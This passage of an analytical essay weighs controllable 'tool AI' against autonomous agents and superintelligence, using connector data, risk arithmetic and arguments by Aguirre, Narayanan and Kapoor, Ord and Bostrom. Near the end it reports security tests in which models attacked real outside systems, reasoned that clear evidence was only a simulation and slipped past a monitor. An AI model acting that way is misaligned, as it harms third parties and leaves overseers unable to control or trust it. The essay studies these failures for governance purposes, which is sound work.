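Stein measured part of this pressure by studying connectors, the ordinary software that an AI system uses. He calls them agent tools, but they are not tool AIs. He collected 177,436 of them from public MCP repositories, covering November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted them into those that read data, those that analyse it, and those that change something outside the system, for instance by editing a file or sending money. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 connectors and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein estimated use from download counts, which were available for about a quarter of the connectors.

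| Share of downloads | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors that act | 27% | 65% |
| Connectors that act, from registered companies only | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose connectors, such as browser control | 41% | 50% |

These are shares of a total that grew from about 80,000 monthly downloads in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. In February 2026, the 35% that didn't act would be about 4.9 million downloads, some 60 times the total for January 2025. So people were also connecting AI to far more sources of information, which a tool needs too.

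A download does not show continued use, because developers may try a connector once and abandon it. The counts also leave out many of the connectors built into chatbots. Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads, so the study provides little evidence about hospitals or health agencies. It also excludes people who use a model without any connectors, so the 65% is not the share of AI use that is agentic. The trend towards action is still large, and it is larger among registered companies.

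In a survey Stein cites, however, 68% of organisations deploying agents typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a person intervened. In high-stakes occupations, the connectors he found usually handled the less dangerous parts of the work. Medical connectors might process images, for example, but not authorise prescriptions. Payments were an exception. The number of connector packages that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

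A limit of ten steps will seem more restrictive as models become able to work alone for longer. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours of skilled human work and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

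Suppose an agent works five times as fast as a person and finishes a 27-hour task in 5.4 hours. If it has to stop for a five-minute approval after each portion that would take a person half an hour, the 54 approvals add 4.5 hours, bringing the total to 9.9. A company with impatient customers would be strongly tempted to drop the approvals. But even with all of them, the task takes little more than a third of the time a person would need, and the reviewer spends only 4.5 hours on it. An organisation that keeps people in charge therefore gives up only part of the benefit of AI.

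A time horizon also describes tasks that the model completes only half the time, so people have good reason to check its work. Progress is slower on work that a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The incentive to use agents is therefore probably strongest in programming and weaker in work like diagnosing an unfamiliar disease, at least for now.

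### Emergencies

An organisation that has resisted competitive pressure to use AI agents may still turn to them in a crisis. During a fast cyberattack, for example, a hospital might let an AI agent choose its own countermeasures because nobody can approve them quickly enough. That could be the right decision, but the hospital might never reverse it.

Governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but his successors were still renewing the emergency more than four decades later. Under American law, such a declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, so an expiry date achieves little if the person who holds the power can extend it. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 and kept them until 1952,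 nearly seven years after the war. By then the police were demanding them for routine purposes, which judges criticised in a 1951 case. Two examples aren't enough to show how often this happens, and people are more likely to remember powers that lasted than those that lapsed on time.

Emergencies can also lead to tighter restrictions. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American financial regulators restricted trading with new circuit breakers. That case may be different because automation helped to cause the emergency. People would have less reason to restrict an agent that had just rescued them.

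The hospital would also find it harder to go back over time, because its security staff might move to other jobs or lose practice. Managers would have a reason to leave the agent on, since they would be blamed more for the next successful attack after turning it off than for a gradual loss of human control. So before delegating to the agent, the hospital should decide how the delegation will end. For instance, the agent's passwords could stop working after 72 hours unless someone outside the security team renewed them.

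LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve high-risk government uses of AI in advance, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. A legislature would be too slow to do this during an attack, but it could approve a standby system beforehand and set the conditions for switching it on and off. This works best for familiar emergencies, because nobody would know beforehand what the system should be allowed to do about a novel hazard.

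### Why organisations might keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that an AI system nobody can control is of limited use to the organisation that owns it. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business, and predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. Organisations already have reasons to be cautious. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice and swamped doctors with false alarms.

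Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and has led the industry in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety contributed to success. Three or four companies are a small sample, and regulators could take these companies' cars off the road, but the explanation is plausible.

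However, Waymo's cars are agents, so the example suggests that companies will keep AI controllable, not that they will keep it non-agentic. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to approve every action usually fails, because the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer monitoring, automatic shut-offs, reversible actions and giving each system only the access it needs. If they are right, the world could be reasonably safe even if the fifth premise is false.

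Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that companies in many industries, including steamboats and meatpacking, have competed by cutting safety when other people bore the harm. Regulation ended this by making the companies pay for the harm. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) doubts that market forces will deal with large, diffuse risks from AI, since AI companies don't bear most of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces may face the strongest pressure to remove people from decisions.

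The fifth premise looks false as a forecast about AI in general, because people are already turning models into agents on a large scale. It is more plausible that particular institutions, such as health agencies and laboratories, will keep the systems they rely on as tools, though they would still have to deal with the agents that others use.

### Holding the line

Aguirre proposes that governments restrict systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Examiners can test generality by setting tasks in many fields, and they can test intelligence too, though not precisely enough for a sharp legal limit. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time barely depends on how the data are analysed, but that a plausible error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If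 that applied to the 27-hour figure, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, so a legal limit of 24 hours would be hard to enforce against that model.

Autonomy is harder still to verify, because it depends on what users do after the test. *Keep the Future Human* recommends combining modest components into systems that are highly general and capable but strictly controllable. An inspector could prove that one such system's off switch works, but the proof would not cover another system that someone later built from the same parts with a different scaffold.

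Restricting access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, gives its developer more control. Aguirre warns that once developers publish the weights, other people can remove most of the safeguards, and generally do. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can record requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. But it can't be sure whether a person or a program is sending the requests. A doctor who reports each test result and asks which dose to try next may send the same messages as a program that runs the trial by itself. Speed and volume are clues, but a careful user could disguise both. Restrictions also can't recall weights that are already public, and they concentrate power in the few companies that hold the rest.

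Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call extraordinary government intervention, which might include a ban on publishing weights. They object partly because such measures restrict people "who are not directly responsible for the harm", in a passage quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes. That is a real drawback, but it has to be weighed against the difficulty of finding the responsible person after a catastrophe.

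Liability avoids this problem because it applies only to those who cause harm. If the records survive, a court can decide who connected a model to a laboratory and whether they were careless. But liability doesn't verify in advance that a system is a tool, and it deters companies only up to what they can afford to lose. Suppose a company worth $5 billion could earn an extra $10 million a year by letting its system act without approval, at a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm to society is $100 million a year, but the company can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year and taking the risk is profitable. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap if insurers were willing to cover hazards that nobody can describe.

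Companies can also set rules for their own models. In September 2026 Microsoft opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which is meant to guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft would require models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

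These are rules for controllable agents, so they would not keep Microsoft's models non-agentic. Outsiders could test some of them, for example by interrupting a model during a task and recording whether it stops. Such tests can't establish how the model would behave in a situation the testers never thought of. The code also covers only Microsoft's own models. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that it doesn't bind the models from other developers that Microsoft hosts for its customers.

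Independent auditors can see more than the public, but they may not be able to share what they see. When METR wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave it access to internal information, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers had to trust its judgement about evidence they couldn't examine. An audit of whether a company's systems had remained tools could have the same problem.

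It may be easier to check the places where AI systems affect the outside world. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require human authentication for consequential actions such as large financial transfers. A company that makes DNA to order could refuse any order that a named person hadn't confirmed, whichever model or scaffold produced it. An inspector could check this by placing test orders, but not whether the person understood the order before confirming it. A rule at one company also wouldn't stop an agent from using another supplier.

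## Dangers of general tools, and how they compare with the alternatives

The sixth premise of the middle path is that its remaining dangers are smaller than those of the alternatives, autonomous superintelligence and a collection of narrow tools. A tool with no aims can still contribute to a catastrophe if its users have terrible aims or trust it when it is wrong.

### Misuse

Someone who wants a chemical weapon could try to hire a team of chemists, but as Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human*, this takes a lot of money, and the chemists would have to agree to do something plainly illegal and dangerous. Human experts are a safeguard because they can refuse, resign or call the police. A capable AI model could give far more people expert help that follows their instructions. Aguirre thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough to prevent this, as long as developers control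 who can use and modify their models.

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews three ways AI might lead to a global catastrophe. People could use it to fight more destructive wars, or it could advance sciences such as biology faster than people learn to govern them. The third, which is the only one that requires the AI to be an agent, is that people could lose control of a very capable autonomous system.

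Biology is probably the most worrying field for misuse. Advances there reduce the money, equipment and expertise needed to make a dangerous pathogen, and a general tool could reduce the expertise further. Few groups want to cause a global catastrophe, but ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out nerve agent attacks. Suppose 80 people in the world would release a pandemic pathogen if they could, and 1 person in 100,000 has the skill. If the wish and the skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.0008. If tools gave the skill to 1 person in 100, the expected number would rise to 0.8, even with no increase in the number of people who want to do it.

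Estimates of the danger differ widely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at about 1 in 30 over a century. Aird's (2020) database of such estimates also includes one of 0.0002% from James Fodor, about 17,000 times lower. Fodor was estimating only extinction, whereas Ord also counted a collapse or dystopia from which humanity could never recover, but this difference surely doesn't explain the whole gap. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks an engineered disease is most likely to cause extinction in combination with other disasters.

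People certainly try to misuse AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including surveillance, influence operations and biology. We can't infer from these cases how often people succeed without being caught, and not all of them are evidence about tools, because Claude can also work as an agent.

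People who misuse a tool have to direct each stage themselves, which they may not have to do with an agent. This limits how much a small group can do at once. The group's messages and purchases also leave evidence that the police can find.

### Honest errors and forecasts

Suppose 1,000 health agencies each have a 1% chance of choosing a harmful treatment for a new disease. If they decide independently, about 10 will get it wrong, and the results from the other 990 will soon expose the mistake. If they all follow one model with the same 1% chance of error, the average number of mistakes is still 10, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 agencies get it wrong together and none has a better result to compare with.

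The shared model might be worth having for ordinary decisions, especially if it makes fewer errors than the agencies would. For a catastrophe, the chance of every agency failing at once matters more than the average error rate. Subtle errors are the most dangerous, because a treatment that obviously fails will prompt an investigation, while one that slowly damages the liver could reach millions of patients before anyone investigates. Officials who rely too heavily on the model would make this worse. Using several models built in different ways would help, as would letting some agencies work without one.

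An accurate forecast can also do damage by changing what people do. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers stay calm but a 99% chance if they panic, and they will panic if a trusted model publishes a figure above 20%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be correct. If developers rewarded the model for the accuracy of its published forecasts, measured by average squared error, it would score better by announcing 99%, because the outcome would then be more certain. Its expected squared error would be about 0.01 (0.99 × 0.01), compared with about 0.05 (0.05 × 0.95) if it announced 5%.

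A model without that reward wouldn't steer toward the collapse, but someone would still have to decide which of the two correct forecasts to publish. People could ask the model what would happen if it published nothing, and show the answer only to regulators. This would be harder with a novel hazard, because nobody would know how the public might react to it.

A tool can also cause trouble by working well. Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) mentions non-agentic systems that upset nuclear strategy as a side effect of their intended function. For example, a model that had no goal but could locate submarines from ocean data would be useful to marine scientists. Even if its users had no hostile intentions, a country that relied on hidden submarines to deter an attack might then fear losing them all in a first strike, and be more tempted to fire first in a crisis.

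### Persuasion, work and power

Aguirre sorts the risks of tool AI into four classes. The first is misuse of dangerous knowledge. The second is machines that impersonate people, which could lead to better scams and disrupt public debate. The third is the loss of jobs and the automation of decisions that machines shouldn't make, such as judicial ones. The fourth is persuasion tailored to one person, probably to hold their attention and sell them things.

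None of the last three looks likely to cause human extinction directly, but they could weaken the response to a novel hazard. A health agency can't organise a quarantine if people can't tell its announcements from fakes. Job losses could also leave fewer experienced people to direct the tools in an emergency.

Concentrated power is a more direct danger. Seizing or keeping control of a country has usually required the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and analysts, some of whom may refuse. Tools that did the work of most of those analysts would remove part of this obstacle. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition even if everyone survived.

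Restricting access to a model's weights helps to prevent misuse, but it can also concentrate power. Aguirre doubts that publishing the weights would spread power very far, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. He would prefer public or nonprofit developers, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. These proposals are sensible, but he acknowledges that they have few working examples.

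### What generality adds

A collection of narrow tools would avoid some of these dangers. Aguirre notes that many of the most capable AI systems are narrow, and that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as training GPT-4. He also argues that people don't need an AI nuclear physicist to do better nuclear physics, because human nuclear physicists could use better tools. The Future of Life Institute's interview with him, *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements*, describes him as favouring "purpose-built" tools under meaningful human control.

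General tools add the most when people don't know which fields a problem belongs to, since narrow tools are likely to be enough when they do. Twenty fields of science form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and nobody will build a separate tool for every combination in case a hazard falls there. Experts can make connections between fields themselves, as they did with the ozone hole, but a broad model could help them search much faster.

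A general tool's breadth also helps attackers. Suppose an attack has five stages, each needing different expertise, and an amateur group has a 20% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. A narrow tool that raised one stage to 80% would make success four times as likely, at about 0.13%. A general tool that raised every stage to only 50% would make it almost 100 times as likely, at about 3%.

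Defenders gain less from the same kind of tool if they already have experts. A team with a 90% chance of success at each of five stages succeeds overall 59% of the time, and raising each chance to 95% increases that to 77%. This comparison probably understates how much the tool would help defenders against novel hazards, since their experts would start with much lower chances too. Some stages of an attack also require laboratory skill or materials that a model can't supply.

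The case for general tools is strong for noticing and diagnosing unfamiliar hazards, but weaker for detailed design work in dangerous fields. Developers could therefore give the public a broad model that can't do the most dangerous work, and give vetted laboratories narrow tools that can. This would slow down outsiders with good ideas, and people would have to agree on which knowledge is dangerous before they understood the hazard. But it would preserve much of the protection while giving attackers less help with the hardest stages of an attack.

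### When superintelligence would pay off

Superintelligence might protect people better than tools do, but humanity would first have to survive building it. Suppose tools leave a yearly risk of catastrophe r, and superintelligence would lower it to r′, but building superintelligence carries a one-off risk x. The chance of surviving T years is about e^(−rT) with tools and (1 − x)e^(−r′T) with superintelligence. Superintelligence gives the better chance only if

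T > −ln(1 − x) / (r − r′)

When x is small, −ln(1 − x) is only slightly larger than x, so the break-even time is roughly the one-off risk divided by the yearly reduction in risk. In the same way, $1,000 of insulation that saves $100 a year pays for itself in ten years.

Most of the yearly risk from unforeseen hazards appears to be man-made. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) infers from the 200,000 years that humans have survived that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes, including unknown ones, is likely below 1 in 87,000. According to Aird's database, Ord's *The Precipice* puts the risk of existential catastrophe from unforeseen man-made hazards at about 1 in 30 over a century, which is about 1 in 2,950 a year.

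The table shows how many years superintelligence would take to break even. The first two columns of results include only Ord's figure for unforeseen man-made hazards. The last adds all the other non-AI risks he listed, such as engineered pandemics (1 in 30), nuclear war (1 in 1,000) and a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and dystopias (1 in 50). The risks in the last column total about 9% over a century.

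| One-off risk of building superintelligence | It halves the unforeseen risk | It removes the unforeseen risk | It halves all of Ord's non-AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59 years | 30 years | 22 years |
| 5% | 303 years | 151 years | 112 years |
| 20% | 1,316 years | 658 years | 489 years |

The 20% row is close to Ord's own view. In an interview that Aird quotes, he gave humanity an 80% chance of still being in charge of its future after something more intelligent arrives. Anyone who accepts both of Ord's figures should therefore be very reluctant to build superintelligence soon just to protect against unforeseen hazards. Including known hazards strengthens the case for building it, but the break-even time is still almost five centuries.

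These results depend heavily on the inputs. Ord said each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. With x at 5%, halving an unforeseen risk of 1 in 10 over a century gives a break-even time of about 97 years, compared with about 918 years if the risk is 1 in 90. Aird thinks even this range is too narrow, and that uncertainty about orders of magnitude may be appropriate. He also couldn't tell whether Ord's separate estimate of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI includes misuse and non-agentic AI. If it does, part of that risk belongs in r.

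Ord later returned to climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI in *The Precipice Revisited*, but not to unforeseen hazards. His 2020 figure for those is therefore still the one to use, though it would be hard to say what evidence should change it.

### How tools change the calculation

The first column of the table assumes that tools don't affect the unforeseen risk. If tools cut that risk by a quarter, while superintelligence would cut it by half, the gap between r and r′ would shrink by half. The break-even times would then double, to 119 years for x = 1% and 605 years for x = 5%, so better tools make superintelligence less urgent.

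Tools could also increase r. Suppose misuse and accidents with general tools add another 1 in 30 over a century. If superintelligence halved this risk too, it would break even after 30 years for x = 1% and 151 years for x = 5%. If it prevented all of the added risk, the figures would be 20 and 101 years. But to prevent all misuse, a superintelligence would have to control much of what people do, and that power might itself be dangerous.

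The risk is unlikely to stay constant. Aguirre expects any level of AI capability to spread eventually, because software is easy to copy. If the gap between r and r′ grew by 2% a year, the break-even time for x = 5% would fall from 303 years to about 98. But defences may also improve, which could shrink the gap.

A more basic problem is that one group's decision to use only tools may not prevent others from building superintelligence, and may just delay it. Comparing tools with the alternatives is therefore most useful to governments that could enforce a common decision.

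It also treats the choice as superintelligence now or never, although people could build it later, when x might be lower. Suppose x starts at 5% and falls by 2% of its current value each year. The first year of delay lowers x by 0.1 percentage points, to 4.9%. If superintelligence would halve the unforeseen risk, waiting that year adds only about 0.017 percentage points of risk. Waiting remains worthwhile for about 89 years, until the yearly fall in x no longer exceeds the risk added by another year of waiting. If x fell by 10% a year, the best time to build it would be after about 33 years.

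Faster safety progress leads to an earlier launch here because x becomes very small sooner. Larger background risks also shorten the wait. If superintelligence would halve all of Ord's non-AI risks, the wait falls from 89 years to 40. If nobody makes progress on safety, waiting only adds risk for those who intend to eventually build superintelligence.

In the model, superintelligence does give better odds of survival over very long periods. With x = 5% and the unforeseen risk halved, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 17% with superintelligence and 3% with tools alone. This agrees with Yudkowsky's survival arithmetic, which is still compatible with relying on tools for several decades.

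### Bostrom's case for moving sooner

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence reaches a very different answer, mainly because he counts years of life for people who are already alive. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it at once then increases expected lifespan if

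(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and points out that about 170,000 people die every day.

His more general formula, if the quality of life stays the same, is x < 1 − m₁/m₀, where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Forty years of remaining life corresponds to an m₀ of 2.5%. If superintelligence did nothing for medicine but halved Ord's unforeseen risk, m₁ would be about 2.483%, and the highest acceptable x would be 0.7%. Life extension therefore accounts for almost all of the 97%. Even a modest increase in remaining life expectancy, from 40 years to 60, would raise the highest acceptable x to 33%.

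Bostrom also considers waiting for safety research, and usually finds that the best delay is a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. In his model, many of the people alive today die during a delay, before they can benefit. If x starts at 5% and falls by 10% a year, the first year of waiting lowers x by half a percentage point, but about 2.5% of people die that year. Launching immediately is therefore best in his model, whereas waiting about 33 years was best in the survival calculation.

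Under many assumptions, he favours developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment. Discounting future years of life makes longer delays worthwhile. He sets aside the interests of people who don't exist yet, but cites his earlier work showing that even very long delays could be best if those people count.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks this omission is serious. Bostrom's earlier work helped make future generations central to discussions of existential risk, and Häggström objects that Bostrom can disown the policy by saying he only worked out what one ethical view implies. The charge of evasion seems too strong, because Bostrom stated the restriction plainly. But a policymaker might well remember the 97% without the restriction.

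Häggström also objects that Bostrom's model measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He suspects most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Many also care about future generations, but when Bostrom discusses concern for others, he considers only people alive today. Häggström thinks a solid majority should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't demand that everyone on Earth agree, because that would amount to a ban.

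Bostrom could answer that nobody consented to ageing either, and that a majority in favour of delay would impose an earlier death on people who wanted to take the risk. That would be a real loss. Still, exposing someone to a new danger is importantly different from failing to cure them, especially when the danger could also prevent all later generations from existing.

Bostrom's argument would also be weaker if people could extend life with tools. If medical research with tools raised remaining life expectancy to 700 years, the highest acceptable x would fall from 97% to 50%. Raising it to 80 years would lower the limit only to 94%, so tools would have to nearly cure ageing to change his answer much. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer without superintelligence and calls this "a real cost".

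### What tests of current agents reveal

Everyone in this debate needs an estimate of x, which nobody has a good way to measure. The most relevant evidence comes from current agents, which are far weaker than superintelligence but already do things their developers did not expect.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems outside the tests during security testing. The company had asked the models to find a hidden piece of information and told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Nobody had told the models which systems they were allowed to attack, and they were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

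The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the situation as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Researchers later reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

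Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to continue when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but this may have been luck, since it usually continued when researchers reran the test.

Anthropic identified two problems, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. The models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. It was assessing its own products, but has given METR access for an independent investigation.

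These incidents support the middle path's concern about agents. A tool would have proposed each step and left a person to carry it out, and that person might have noticed a real company's name. They might also have missed it, because the staff also believed the test was isolated, and each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic thinks isolating the tests properly would have prevented the incidents, so they aren't evidence that only tools can be safe.

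The incidents suggest that developers should be cautious about any low estimate of x that relies on tests, though they don't give a value for x. Anthropic's checks before release hadn't shown that its models might behave this badly. One of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. In a later simulation of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the newer models always said first, correctly, that they were in a simulation, and nobody can be sure how they would behave if they mistook real systems for a simulation.

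### A permanent path or a stage

Aguirre argues that if people wait until they can build superintelligence safely, almost everyone can still enjoy the rewards, whereas a catastrophe caused by rushing would be irreversible. This is a good reason to keep the option open, but whether almost everyone would benefit depends on how long the wait lasts. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people, or roughly 8% of the world's population, would die during a ten-year delay, and about 3.1 billion would die over 50 years.

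Waiting is also less valuable if people don't use the time, or if tools turn into agents meanwhile. Aguirre expects waiting to help partly through AI-assisted science and stronger institutions, and partly through methods for proving that systems will stay within limits. AI has advanced a great deal since he judged the tools of 2025 to be probably manageable, so a long wait would probably require limits on tools too.

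Many people who like the idea of tool AI regard it as temporary. Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, a 2025 project by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, describes a future in which advanced, controllable systems provide many of the benefits people hope to get from more autonomous AI. Thirteen people, including Aguirre and researchers from Google and Anthropic, contributed to this scenario through interviews or comments. Nearly every expert Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred such a future, "at least for the near term".

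In a discussion of the project's launch, a member of the Foresight Institute team said people saw tool AI as a mostly interim solution and might have reacted very differently to a permanent one. A commenter had pointed out that only one of 39 people in an online survey voted to ban AI agents, though the question implied a permanent ban. Neither group was representative. Foresight's scenario relies on tools that are "often narrow in scope", so support for it isn't quite support for the general-purpose tools of the middle path.

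If tools are a stage, people need a way to decide when it should end. Aguirre would wait until superintelligence is "guaranteed safe and beneficial", which could mean waiting indefinitely, given the limits of mathematical proof. The survival calculation suggests a less demanding condition: wait as long as another year of safety work reduces x by more than the extra year of exposure reduces the chance of survival. In the example where x starts at 5% and falls by 10% a year, people would go ahead when x was about 0.15%. That is still a 1 in 650 chance of losing everything, and the formula doesn't determine who has the right to accept that risk for everyone else.
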